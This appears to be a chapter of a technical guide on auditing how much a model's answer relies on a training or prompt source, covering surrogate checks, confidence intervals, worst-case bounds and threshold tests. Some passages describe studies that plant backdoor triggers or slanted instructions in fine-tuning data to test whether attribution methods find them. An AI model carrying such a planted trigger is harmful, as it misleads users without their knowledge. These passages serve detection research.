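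Pan and colleagues report that their method needs up to 30% fewer model runs than existing methods. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the three sentences it scored highest after 20 runs lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.617. The drop was 0.362 for SHAP, an older method that averages the effect of adding each source over many combinations. By 100 runs SHAP was slightly ahead, with 0.704 compared with 0.693. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that broader sampling may give better attributions when the number of runs isn't tightly limited. An auditor who has to defend a finding about one answer can usually do a few hundred runs, so the advantage at low run counts matters less.

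ContextCite did worse in Pan and colleagues' comparison. They suggest that LASSO needs more ablations, but their HotpotQA results make that doubtful. When they deleted ContextCite's top sentence, the similarity between the model's new answer and the original was 0.605 with 20 ablation runs and 0.598 with 60. If too few ablations were the problem, the extra runs should have lowered the similarity more. The fixed penalty may be partly responsible, or differences in the setup may be, since ContextCite ran on a local copy of the model while the other methods used a commercial service.

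Pan and colleagues also argue that a matrix in their algorithm captures interactions between passages, but the algorithm updates this matrix using only the masks, not the outputs. For the same series of masks, the matrix would be identical whether passages A and B were substitutes or the model needed both. The matrix shows which passages the algorithm has tested together, and the surrogate is still linear.

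For training data, retraining takes the most compute, and *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a simulation. It leaves the language model unchanged and learns a small adjustment to the model's output for each of many subsets of the training data. Each adjustment is meant to improve predictions on its own subset without changing predictions on other text. For a new query, *STRIDE* applies the adjustments one at a time, records the changes in loss, and uses LASSO to recover a weight for each training example. In its largest setting, it recovers weights for about 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets, assuming that only about 50 examples matter for any one query.

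Dagli and colleagues train the adjustments with an extra penalty on responses that aren't additive across examples. A linear surrogate should therefore fit the simulated responses well even if retrained models would show strong interactions, so checking the linear fit can't reveal this mismatch. The simulation also imitates extra training on a subset, while an audit concerns the effect of removing one. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not be additive under extreme changes in the data or strong memorisation.

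When tested against actual retraining, the method had an LDS of 0.158 to 0.179 for language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. These were the best results in the comparison, and the calculation for the largest model took only 9.9 hours on one GPU. Seed noise in the retrained models may have lowered the scores, but a rank correlation below 0.2 is still too weak to support a finding about one source. It may be useful for choosing which sources to investigate.

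### Checking the fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out some ablations and testing the surrogate on them. An auditor could fit the surrogate on 100 masks and compare its predictions with the actual outputs on another 20. The auditor should report the typical error in log-odds, not a rank correlation. With 20 held-out masks, this error estimate is uncertain by about 16%.

If the outputs are noisy, even a perfect surrogate will make errors on held-out masks. Ilyas and colleagues estimate this minimum error from the variation between models trained on the same subset. Only the error above the minimum is due to the surrogate. If that excess error stops falling as the auditor adds ablations, the likely causes are interactions or a fixed penalty.

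A surrogate can fit well overall and still fit badly for the audited source. Suppose A and B are again redundant and together add 1 log-odds unit, while a third passage, C, adds 3 units on its own. The surrogate then has an $R^2$ of 0.97 because C accounts for most of the variance, but its prediction for deleting A is still wrong by 0.5 log-odds units.

Direct ablation of the audited source catches this error. For a prompt, it takes one extra run and directly measures reliance under the deletion rule. The surrogate is still useful for finding other passages that carry the same material. If A has a weight of 0.5 but deleting it changes nothing, the prompt probably contains a substitute, and B's weight of 0.5 makes it an obvious candidate. The auditor can then delete both and measure the joint effect.

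Ilyas and colleagues did something similar with training data. For each of 300 test images, they used a datamodel to propose a small set of training images whose removal would make models misclassify the test image, then retrained without that set. About half of the proposed sets contained 250 images or fewer. The retrained models misclassified over 90% of the test images. In the remaining cases, removing the proposed set did not cause the misclassification, which is why the surrogate's proposals need to be checked by retraining.

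Pairwise terms show whether two sources are substitutes or complements. Adding the product $v_A v_B$ to the redundancy example gives a perfect fit:

$$g = v_A + v_B - v_A v_B$$

A negative coefficient on the product means that the passages can replace each other. When the model needs both passages, the fit is $g = v_A v_B$, with a positive coefficient. A prompt with 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few dozen ablations, so the auditor should test only pairs among the strongest sources. With four sources, the auditor can instead run all 16 combinations while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. This also reveals interactions among three or four passages, which pairwise terms miss.

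A surrogate should not support a finding in any of these cases:

- Direct ablation puts the reliance on the other side of the limit. The direct result should then replace the surrogate's estimate.
- The auditor can't remove the source directly, and the held-out error above the noise is as large as the gap between the estimate and the limit.
- An interaction involving the source is large enough to change the outcome.
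- The finding is that the answer does not rely on the source, and the only evidence is a weight of zero. The penalty or a duplicate could also have caused it.
- The auditor has tested the surrogate only on simulated ablations, such as those in STRIDE.

ContextCite can also give a document a weight of zero when a statement depends on it only through an earlier part of the response. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," using a document that gives the year of birth. When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still compute the age without the document. To detect this indirect reliance, the auditor has to score both sentences together or have the model regenerate the whole response without the document.

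## Confidence intervals for reliance estimates

The width of a confidence interval depends on which part of the work the auditor imagines repeating. Software will compute an interval from any list of numbers, but the interval is useful only if the numbers vary for the same reasons that could make the audit claim wrong.

### Matching the resampling unit to the claim

The resampling unit is whatever the auditor treats as a fresh, independent draw. The right unit follows from the claim:

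| Claim | Unit to resample | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This training recipe relies on the source for this question | Training runs | The question |
| This passage has a certain weight in the surrogate for this prompt | Ablation masks | The model and the prompt |
| The deployed model relies on the document for questions of this kind | Prompts | The model |
| This training recipe relies on the source for questions of this kind | Training runs and prompts | Neither |

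A claim about one model may not hold for other models trained with the same recipe. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. The original BERT scored above all 25 on a benchmark of duplicate questions and below them on a reading benchmark. They acknowledge that differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but a confidence interval computed by resampling the test questions for the original model alone would not have revealed these differences in scores.

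Deleting a document from one prompt and scoring the original answer involves no sampling error, so a confidence interval only makes sense for a claim about a wider class of prompts.

Prompts can also come in clusters. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of whether image classifiers keep using visual cues after someone removes them, pairs images with cues but resamples whole images. Pairs from the same image are likely to resemble each other, as are questions about the same patient record, so an auditor should resample whole records. Suppose an auditor asks ten questions about each of 20 records, and results for questions on the same record have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times what it would be for 200 unrelated questions, so the correct interval is almost twice as wide.

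### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

Suppose the auditor trains $R$ pairs of models, each pair with and without the source, and tests every pair on the same $P$ prompts. The variance of the average reliance is a sum over levels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{SP}^2}{RP}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between training runs in average reliance, $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts, and $\sigma_{SP}^2$ is the variance in how particular runs respond to particular prompts. The first term doesn't contain $P$, so adding prompts doesn't change it. The table uses invented variances of 0.16, 0.64 and 0.25.

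| Runs | Prompts | Part due to runs | Part due to prompts | Part due to both | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.0128 | 0.0003 | 0.15 |

A hundred times as many prompts helps less than four times as many training runs. (If each reliance value comes from a surrogate, the masks add another term, which shrinks with the number of masks.)

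Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, give an example of how much a confidence interval can depend on whether it is based on training seeds or images. They compare two ways of scoring which pixels matter to a network that predicts where a person is looking. This is a different kind of attribution from provenance scoring, but the statistics are the same. They trained the network with five seeds, deleted the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each of 2,996 images, and measured how far the prediction moved. Deleting the pixels chosen by one method moved it 1.97 degrees further, on average, than deleting those chosen by the other. The 95% interval was about ±0.58 degrees based on the five seeds and about ±0.10 degrees based on resampling images.

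The image interval is six times narrower because each image's result is averaged over the five networks, and then only the images are resampled. Every replicate uses the same five networks, so the interval leaves out the variation between networks.

Here both intervals exclude zero. In another of their experiments, which used a larger network to predict the orientation of objects, the choice of interval changes the conclusion. The average difference was 7.54 degrees, and the image interval, 7.22 to 7.86, excludes zero. But the difference had the opposite sign for one of the five seeds, and the seed-level p-value was 0.094, which implies an interval from about −2 to 17 degrees.

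One way to include both levels is the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues, which resamples both seeds and test items with replacement in every replicate. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on long observational records of people and households, shows how much resampling the seeds can matter. For one comparison between households, averaging over five seeds and resampling only the households gave an interval of +0.0004 to +0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to +0.0128, and the experimenters reported no effect.

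The order of the draws matters too. In *Inference Dynamics*, each replicate first draws seeds and then draws images within each seed. If every seed gets its own draw of images, luck in the choice of images partly cancels across seeds, which can't happen in the real experiment because all the seeds share one test set. The bootstrap then divides $\sigma_P^2$ by $RP$ when it should divide by $P$. Sellam and colleagues avoid this by using one draw of images for all seeds in a replicate.

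A bootstrap over very few seeds also gives an interval that is too narrow. With three seeds, one replicate in 27 (about 3.7%) draws the lowest seed all three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval excludes at each end, so if seeds cause most of the variation, the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

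### An interval from five paired runs

With few runs, a t-interval is safer than a bootstrap because its multiplier allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. Suppose an auditor trains five pairs of models, one model in each pair with the source and the other without it, using the same seed for both. The log-odds of the audited answer are higher with the source by 0.9, 1.4, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7.

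The mean is 0.90. The squared deviations from it sum to 0.58, and dividing by $5 - 1 = 4$ gives a variance of 0.145 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.38}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.17$$

For five observations the two-sided 95% multiplier is 2.78, so the interval is $0.90 \pm 2.78 \times 0.17$, or 0.43 to 1.37. The familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give 0.57 to 1.23, but intervals computed that way from five observations cover the true mean only about 88% of the time.

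If the claim is only that reliance is at least some amount, the auditor can use a one-sided bound. Its multiplier is 2.13, and the 95% lower bound is 0.54. The auditor should decide between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. (How to compare either with a limit is a separate decision.)

The first few additional runs narrow the interval quickly, because both the multiplier and the standard error fall. With the same standard deviation, the interval would be ±0.95 for three pairs, ±0.47 for five, ±0.27 for ten and ±0.18 for twenty.

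Much of the precision in this example comes from pairing. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, both with and without the source. If the auditor had used unrelated seeds, the standard error would be $\sqrt{(0.36 + 0.36)/5} = 0.38$, and the interval would run from 0.02 to 1.78. The paired differences vary much less than differences between unrelated runs would, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the log-odds of the two models in a pair.

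Sellam and colleagues pair models by starting both versions from the same pretrained checkpoint. Sharing a seed may correlate the results much less when training starts from scratch, because training can be chaotic enough for the two runs to diverge. If the correlation is zero, pairing makes the interval about 20% wider, because five differences give a less precise variance estimate than ten separate results. The auditor therefore has reason to try a few pairs first.

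The interval is for the average over retrainings of this recipe. A single future pair of runs could differ by much more or much less. The 95% prediction interval for one new pair is

$$0.90 \pm 2.78 \times 0.38 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

or −0.26 to 2.06. This range includes zero, although the interval for the average does not.

The t-interval also assumes that the differences are roughly normal, but five are too few to check this. If one training run in 20 gives a very different result from the rest, a sample of five will include no such run 77% of the time, and the interval will then be too narrow.

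### Intervals for surrogate weights

The natural way to bootstrap a surrogate weight is to resample the ablation masks. The auditor draws $n$ masks with replacement from the original $n$, keeping each mask with its output, then repeats the whole fitting procedure and records the weight. After a few thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded weights are the endpoints of the 95% interval. When the masks ablate training data, each mask has its own training run, so the interval also includes seed variance.

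An auditor who chooses the penalty by checking predictions on held-out masks should keep all copies of a mask in the same set when bootstrapping. A resample can contain the same mask several times, and if copies land in both the fitting set and the held-out set, the surrogate is tested on some of the masks it was fitted to. This makes a weak penalty look better than it is.

Textbook formulas for the standard error of a regression weight don't work for LASSO. They require inverting a matrix that has no inverse when there are more sources than masks, as with 98 sentences and 32 masks. The inverse usually exists if the auditor applies the formulas only to the sentences that LASSO kept. But the formulas assume that those sentences were chosen in advance, and LASSO chose them partly because they looked strong in these particular masks.

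The bootstrap avoids the matrix problem but does not correct the shrinkage caused by the penalty. Suppose a source's weight would be 0.50 without the penalty, the standard error is 0.01, and the penalty removes 0.04, as it does at ContextCite's setting. The bootstrap interval will typically be about 0.44 to 0.48, and only about 2% of such intervals will contain 0.50. More ablations lower that percentage because they narrow the interval around 0.46.

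Weak sources have the opposite problem. If the weight is 0.02 and the standard error is again 0.01, nearly every replicate returns exactly zero. The typical interval then runs from 0 to 0, which looks like perfect certainty that the source has no effect.

For a source named in advance, the auditor doesn't need LASSO at all. Random masks are a randomised experiment, so the average output with the source present, minus the average output with it absent, is an unbiased estimate of the average marginal effect. With $n_1$ masks that keep the source and $n_0$ that delete it, the standard error is

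$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the outputs in the two groups. With 256 masks, half of them keeping the source, and standard deviations of 1.5, the standard error is 0.19. Much of that variation comes from the other passages. The auditor can use a separate set of masks to find the strongest ones and then adjust for them. If this lowers the remaining standard deviation to 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.06.

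This interval is for the average marginal effect only, not for the effect of deleting the source from the full prompt.

### Intervals for shares

Some audit questions are about shares, such as what fraction of the support for an answer comes from the prompt. Let $C$ be the drop in log-odds when the auditor removes only the document from the prompt, and $T$ the drop when the auditor also removes the matching training data. The share is $C/T$, which is easy to read but unstable when $T$ is near zero, because a small error in $T$ can then greatly change the ratio or reverse its sign.

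A method named after the statistician Edgar Fieller handles this correctly when the estimates are roughly normal. If the true share is $\theta$, then $C - \theta T$ should be zero on average. The interval therefore keeps every value of $\theta$ for which the observed difference is close enough to zero:

$$(C - \theta T)^2 \le t^2\,(v_C - 2\theta c + \theta^2 v_T)$$

Here $v_C$ and $v_T$ are the squared standard errors of $C$ and $T$, $c$ is the covariance between the two estimates, and $t$ is the usual multiplier. The table assumes standard errors of 0.15 for $C$ and 0.20 for $T$, no covariance, and enough runs to use $t = 1.96$.

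| Context effect $C$ | Total effect $T$ | Share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | Every value except those between −1.34 and −0.54 |

The second result is correct, though it looks odd. The interval for the total effect is −0.09 to 0.69, which includes zero, so the data can't rule out very large ratios. They are also consistent with every share from 0 to 1. The usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio would give a finite interval of −0.64 to 1.98, even though the data don't rule out ratios beyond it.

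A bootstrap of the ratio agrees well with Fieller's method when the total is far from zero. In the second example, about 7% of replicates would have a negative total, and the percentiles would depend heavily on those replicates. If both effects come from the same runs, the auditor must resample them together so that the bootstrap includes their covariance. When the interval for the total includes zero, it is better to report the two effects separately and leave out the share.

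The auditor must also specify how to average the context share across runs. Suppose one run has a context effect of 0.5 out of a total of 1.0, and another has 0.1 out of 0.1. The average of the two shares is 0.75, but the average context effect divided by the average total is 0.55. Bin Zaqy and Bent state that their percentage gains are averages of the ratios for each seed, which lets readers reproduce the figures.

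### Differences between specifications

All of these intervals assume that the auditor is estimating the right quantity. In the earlier example, a document had a reliance of 1.79 under deletion and 3.04 under replacement with filler. These figures differ by 1.25 even though neither has any sampling error.

Li and colleagues measured how much such choices matter when there is almost no estimation error. They fitted logistic regression to images of clothing. This problem has a single best solution, so they could calculate the effect of changing an example very accurately. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one part of the specification and ranked them again. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings and the share of examples whose influence kept the same sign.

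| Part changed | Comparison | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong one | 0.747 | 82% |
| Behaviour | Loss and the raw score of the correct label | 0.408 | 57% |
| Intervention | Removing an example and giving it much more weight | 0.771 | 75% |
| Process | One training step and re-optimising after a tiny change in weight | 0.043 | 52% |

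In the second row, 43% of the examples push the two measures of behaviour in opposite directions. For an audit, this is worse than a change in rank because the same example supports the answer under one specification and opposes it under the other. The correlations varied by at most about 0.01 across three seeds, so a conventional confidence interval around any of them would be very narrow.

Loss and soft margin gave identical rankings because, once the signs match, one is a fixed increasing function of the other. The soft margin is usually defined as the log-odds of the correct label. An auditor comparing single models can switch between probabilities and log-odds without changing which source matters most, but averaging over training runs can change the ranking. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.99 with all the data. Without source A it is 0.90 in both of two training runs, and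 without source B it is 0.999 in one and 0.70 in the other. On average, removing B lowers the probability more, but removing A lowers the log-odds more.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then used TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training checkpoints, to search for those 500 examples. On their measure of ranking quality, a random order scores about 0.10 and a perfect one scores 1. TracIn scored 0.872 when they measured the model's behaviour by its score for the answer, and 0.104 when they measured it by the loss on the accompanying explanation.

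The second result was no better than chance, although it varied by only ±0.014 across three training seeds. The first was much more useful. When Li and colleagues removed the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retrained the model, the share of triggered questions with the wrong answer fell from 81% to 5%. No single measure of behaviour was best for every method and task, so an audit standard can't prescribe one for all cases.

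An auditor can fix the specification in advance and report one or two reasonable alternatives beside it, each with its own interval. Pooling the intervals into one wider interval would mix answers to different questions.

### Worst-case intervals for changes in the data

A sampling interval is also computed with the rest of the training data held fixed. If a developer might add or correct examples before the next training run, the auditor may want to know how much those changes could move the score.

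In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute intervals for the scores of input features, such as a patient's age, rather than of sources. They add a few cases with unknown labels and find the highest and lowest scores that could result. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts the average of each group. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf have a disease, the predicted probability is 0.33. With six more patients of unknown status, it could be anywhere from $20/66 = 0.30$ to $26/66 = 0.39$. To get the widest interval, the pessimistic version of the method puts the extra cases in whichever leaves move the score most.

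These bounds require no assumption about how likely each outcome is, but they assume that the tree's structure stays the same. A small change in the training data can produce a different tree.

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, construct worst-case intervals for influence. They allow the training distribution to move by up to a distance $\varepsilon$ and take

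$$\text{score} \pm \varepsilon L$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the data move. For convex models, which have a single best solution, they prove that the interval contains the leave-one-out influence if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to allow for removing one example but small enough for a linear approximation to hold.

Neural networks don't meet this condition, so for them the intervals apply to TRAK scores with the gradients held fixed. The first attempt measured changes in the data by ordinary distance. It produced intervals so wide that they all overlapped, and it could guarantee the order of 0% of the pairs compared. TRAK's inverse matrix divides by the variance of the training gradients in each direction, and in the network tested, the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest. A shift in a low-variance direction can therefore be tiny by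 ordinary distance but still change the score enormously.

Li, Li and Chen then measured distance relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. A shift in a low-variance direction counts as large under this measure, so fewer such shifts fall within $\varepsilon$. The new measure made $L$ 76 times smaller, and the method could guarantee the order of 68.7% of pairs.

That is more useful, but the two percentages bound different sets of changes. Much of the gain comes from no longer counting the most damaging shifts as small, so it is fair to ask whether those shifts could happen in practice. The percentage also depends on the chosen $\varepsilon$, and the interval leaves out effects beyond the linear approximation.

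The evidence for deep networks is also limited. Li, Li and Chen trained only the 5,130 parameters in the last layer of an image classifier. Training only the last layer is usually a convex problem, so the experiment avoids the main difficulty of full training, in which the features also change.

One step in their algorithm also weakens the guarantee for unusual queries. It caps self-influence, which is large when a query is unlike the training data, at twice the highest value among the training examples. Because $L$ grows with the square root of self-influence, a query whose self-influence is four times the cap gets an interval half as wide as it would without the cap. They describe the cap as conservative, but a conservative choice would widen the interval.

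For a whole source, worst-case intervals may be too wide to be useful. Removing 400 examples can move the training distribution up to 400 times as far as removing one, and the width grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. These intervals also have no probability attached, so the auditor can't add them to a standard error. They can serve as a separate stress test if the allowed changes are ones the developer might actually make.

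### What to report with an interval

*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) is a good example for an audit report to follow because it is open about the limits of its intervals. It tests how much text a trained decoder can recover from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The paper states that each main result comes from a single trained decoder, that its intervals come from resampling test items, and that a decoder trained with another seed could score outside those intervals.

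An audit report should give the following beside each interval:

- the specification and the unit of measurement
- the resampling unit and how many independent units there were, which may be five training runs even if there were thousands of outputs
- what stayed fixed in every repetition
- how the auditor computed the interval, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- whether the auditor named the source in advance or picked it for its high score, which makes an ordinary interval too optimistic
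- any known error outside the interval, such as the surrogate's error on held-out ablations or a score of the wrong magnitude
- the individual results, if there are only a few.

For the five paired runs, the statement could read:

> Removing source X from the training data lowers the log-odds of this answer by 0.90 on average (two-sided 95% t-interval 0.43 to 1.37). The estimate comes from five pairs of training runs with matched seeds, in which the log-odds fell by 0.9, 1.4, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. We named the source before training. The interval reflects variation between training runs. It does not apply to other questions, other ways of removing the source or changes in the rest of the training data.

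## Testing whether an influence exceeds training noise

An auditor needs one test to determine whether an estimated influence exceeds training noise and a different test to determine whether it is above or below a limit. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues developed *f-INE* for the first question and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### Telling two distributions apart

A model is trained many times with a source and many times without it, and the same output is measured for each run. Someone then sees that output for one more run and has to guess whether the source was missing. Saying that it was missing when it was there is a false alarm, and the opposite mistake is a miss. A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Panda and colleagues call the curve of the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate the f-influence of the source. If the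 source has no effect, nobody can do better than chance, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means missing 95% of the runs without the source.

If the outputs are normal with the same spread in both groups, one number describes the whole curve:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the miss rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal distribution. $\mu$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the miss rate is 74% when $\mu = 1$ and 9% when $\mu = 3$.

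Since $\mu$ is the reliance divided by the standard deviation between runs, it can't be compared with a limit in log-odds. A reliance of 0.9 gives $\mu = 1.5$ if the standard deviation is 0.6, and $\mu = 9$ if it is 0.1. A developer could lower $\mu$ just by making training noisier.

Panda and colleagues use an example to show why the mean is not enough. Removing one training example raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing another raises it by 1% with probability 0.1, so the average gain is the same. (A figure caption gives the first effect as a loss, but the argument only works if it is a gain.) A developer who will retrain once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first example, but one who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 gets the full 1%.

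The trade-off curves don't show which example matters more either, because they cross and the order depends on the false-alarm rate. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5% between runs, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the removal of the first example in 1.7% of runs and the removal of the second in 4.6%. At a 50% false-alarm rate, the figures are 58% and 55%.

Panda and colleagues use a version of the central limit theorem to restore a single ordering of the curves. Training is a long series of small steps, and if no single step reveals much about the source, the combined curve approaches the normal one, which is described by a single parameter $\mu$. However, the theorem combines the evidence from every step, which only gives an upper bound on what the final model reveals. The final model's curve can have a different shape, for example when an effect appears in only one run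 in ten. Such effects are plausible because training is chaotic early on.

Measuring the curve directly would take hundreds of training runs with the source and hundreds without it. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the organisers' report on a machine unlearning competition, uses a similar approach. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of data without retraining from scratch. The paper compares the outputs of unlearned and retrained models one example at a time, because two algorithms with similar overall scores can behave very differently on individual examples.

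### Estimating the score in one run

*f-INE* avoids the repeated retraining by collecting its samples during a single run:

1. Train the model on all the data. Train an auxiliary model on the same data from different initial weights.
2. After each pass through the data, draw a random batch without the source and add the source to it. Record the average similarity between the gradients in this batch and the gradient of the test example.
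3. Do the same for another random batch, this time without adding the source.
4. Subtract the auxiliary model's similarity from both numbers, to reduce trends that the two models share.
5. After training, compare the list of numbers with the source to the list without it. Compute $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ at every cut-off, and keep the largest $\mu$.

The definition requires the second list to come from models trained without the source, but in this procedure the model always trains on the source, and only the second scoring batch omits it. The score shows whether the source's gradients stand out from those of ordinary batches. That may be a good sign of influence, but Panda and colleagues don't check the single-run $\mu$ against retraining without the source.

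The score also describes a typical step, not the whole of training. Under the paper's bound, the influence over $k$ equal steps can be up to $\sqrt{k}$ times that of one step, or ten times for 100 steps. This matters when comparing a source's score with a limit, but not when ranking sources.

### Results and weak points

In the main experiment, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. More than 60% of the planted examples were in the top 20% of *f-INE*'s ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. *f-INE* also did better than LESS with planted examples about abortion.

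This is useful for making a shortlist, but the top 20% contains about 210 examples, of which roughly 180 were not planted. An auditor could not report an example as planted just because it was in that group.

*f-INE*'s scores also varied less between runs. Panda and colleagues calculated a coefficient of variation for each example, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the size of the mean score. The average was 64% lower than for LESS, though they used only three seeds. On MNIST, they measured how much the sets of top-ranked examples overlapped between seeds, where 1 means identical sets. The conference poster lists overlaps of 0.938 for *f-INE*, 0.736 for TRAK and 0.564 for TracIn. But *f-INE* beat TracIn by only 0.05% at finding mislabelled MNIST images, so the extra stability brought almost no extra accuracy on this task.

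One weakness is that measurements from the same run are not independent. Comparing gradients instead of losses removes some of the trend, and the auxiliary model removes more, but neighbouring checkpoints can still resemble each other. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 that fades steadily with distance, 100 checkpoints estimate the average about as precisely as 11 independent ones. All the checkpoints also share one seed, so even a thousand of them would not show how a run with a different seed might turn out.

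Keeping the largest $\mu$ over all cut-offs also biases the score away from zero. Consider a source with no effect and two lists of 100 independent numbers each. By chance, the five highest of the 200 numbers split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 between the lists about 37% of the time. A 4-to-1 split gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.99) - \Phi^{-1}(0.96) = 2.33 - 1.75 = 0.58$$

or $-0.58$ if the split is the other way. The same can happen with the five lowest numbers. At least 60% of sources with no effect would therefore get a score of 0.58 or more in size. A 5-to-0 split makes $\mu$ infinite, and the printed algorithm has no rule for that case, although the code may have one.

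The bias may also make the coefficient of variation look too low. The main text describes keeping the largest $\mu$, which would raise a weak example's mean score and so lower its coefficient. The printed algorithm instead keeps the value with the largest magnitude. That value's sign could flip between seeds, which would raise the coefficient.

Panda and colleagues present one planted example, a short story about Biden's childhood, as a success for comparing whole distributions. It scored 2.64 with *f-INE* and only 0.04 with LESS, because the two lists had similar averages but one had a long tail. The tail may be a real signal, but a few values there can determine the score, and it is also where taking the maximum picks up the most noise.

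An auditor can check for dependence between checkpoints and bias from the search over cut-offs by using placebo sources, which are random groups of ordinary examples, each the same size as the audited source. Running the full procedure on a few hundred placebos shows how large the score gets without any special influence. Their scores include the dependence and the bias because they go through the same checkpoints and the same search.

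### Why zero is the wrong comparison

*f-INE*'s informal definition calls a source influential if the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the model trained on the full data. The answer depends on the number of runs, as it did in the 2023 t-tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Take a source whose removal lowers the log-odds by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38 between paired runs. Five pairs would almost never detect it, while 3,000 pairs would have about an 82% chance. Few auditors can train 3,000 pairs of models, but testing a document on 3,000 prompts is easy. Almost any source has some tiny effect, so a large enough test would find nearly every source influential. ($\mu$ itself doesn't grow with the number of runs, but the evidence that it differs from zero does.)

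Tests of unlearning have the same problem. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that a sensitive test will reject a model that a developer has properly retrained from scratch without the data if the training settings were different, because the two distributions of models still differ.

With too little data, a test can miss a real difference and give a high p-value. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, compares a model that has supposedly forgotten some invented facts with one that never trained on them. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and treats a high p-value as strong forgetting. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) also treats a p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting.

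Under this rule, a developer can pass by asking fewer questions. If the largest gap is 0.20, the p-value is about 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.0007 with 200, even though the forgetting is equally poor. Two of the benchmark's test sets have these sizes, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that every method it compares gets a worse p-value on the larger one. The paper describes the p-value as a measure of detectability, not magnitude.

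Failing to detect reliance does not show that reliance is absent. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) makes a related point about unlearning scores that look no better than chance. The researchers first measured the chance level using exact retraining and refits that involved no deletion. None of the approximate methods they tested met all three criteria when compared with these references. The criteria were removing signs that the data had been in training, shifting the targeted behaviour, and keeping the model useful.

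### One test for each side of the limit

An audit needs a test that can show reliance is above the limit $L$ and another that can show it is below. The first is a minimum-effect test. Its null hypothesis is that reliance is at most $L$, and the auditor rejects it if

$$\frac{\hat r - L}{\mathrm{SE}} > t_{0.95}$$

where $t_{0.95}$ is the one-sided multiplier. This is the same as asking whether the one-sided 95% lower bound is above $L$.

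The second is an equivalence test, which assumes that reliance is at least $L$ until the data show otherwise. The auditor rejects that assumption if $(L - \hat r)/\mathrm{SE} > t_{0.95}$, which means that the 95% upper bound is below $L$. If the standard also prohibits strong influence against an answer, the auditor must show that reliance is above $-L$ as well. Statisticians call this pair of checks two one-sided tests. Both pass only if the ordinary 90% interval lies entirely between $-L$ and $L$.

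The five paired runs from the earlier example had a mean reliance of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.17. The one-sided bounds are 0.54 and 1.26.

| Limit | Different from zero? | Shown to be above the limit? | Shown to be below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes (p = 0.006) | Yes | No |
| 1.0 | Yes (p = 0.006) | No | No |
| 1.5 | Yes (p = 0.006) | No | Yes |

The test against zero gives the same result in every row because it doesn't use the limit. At a limit of 1.0, neither of the other tests succeeds, so the auditor has shown neither a breach nor compliance.

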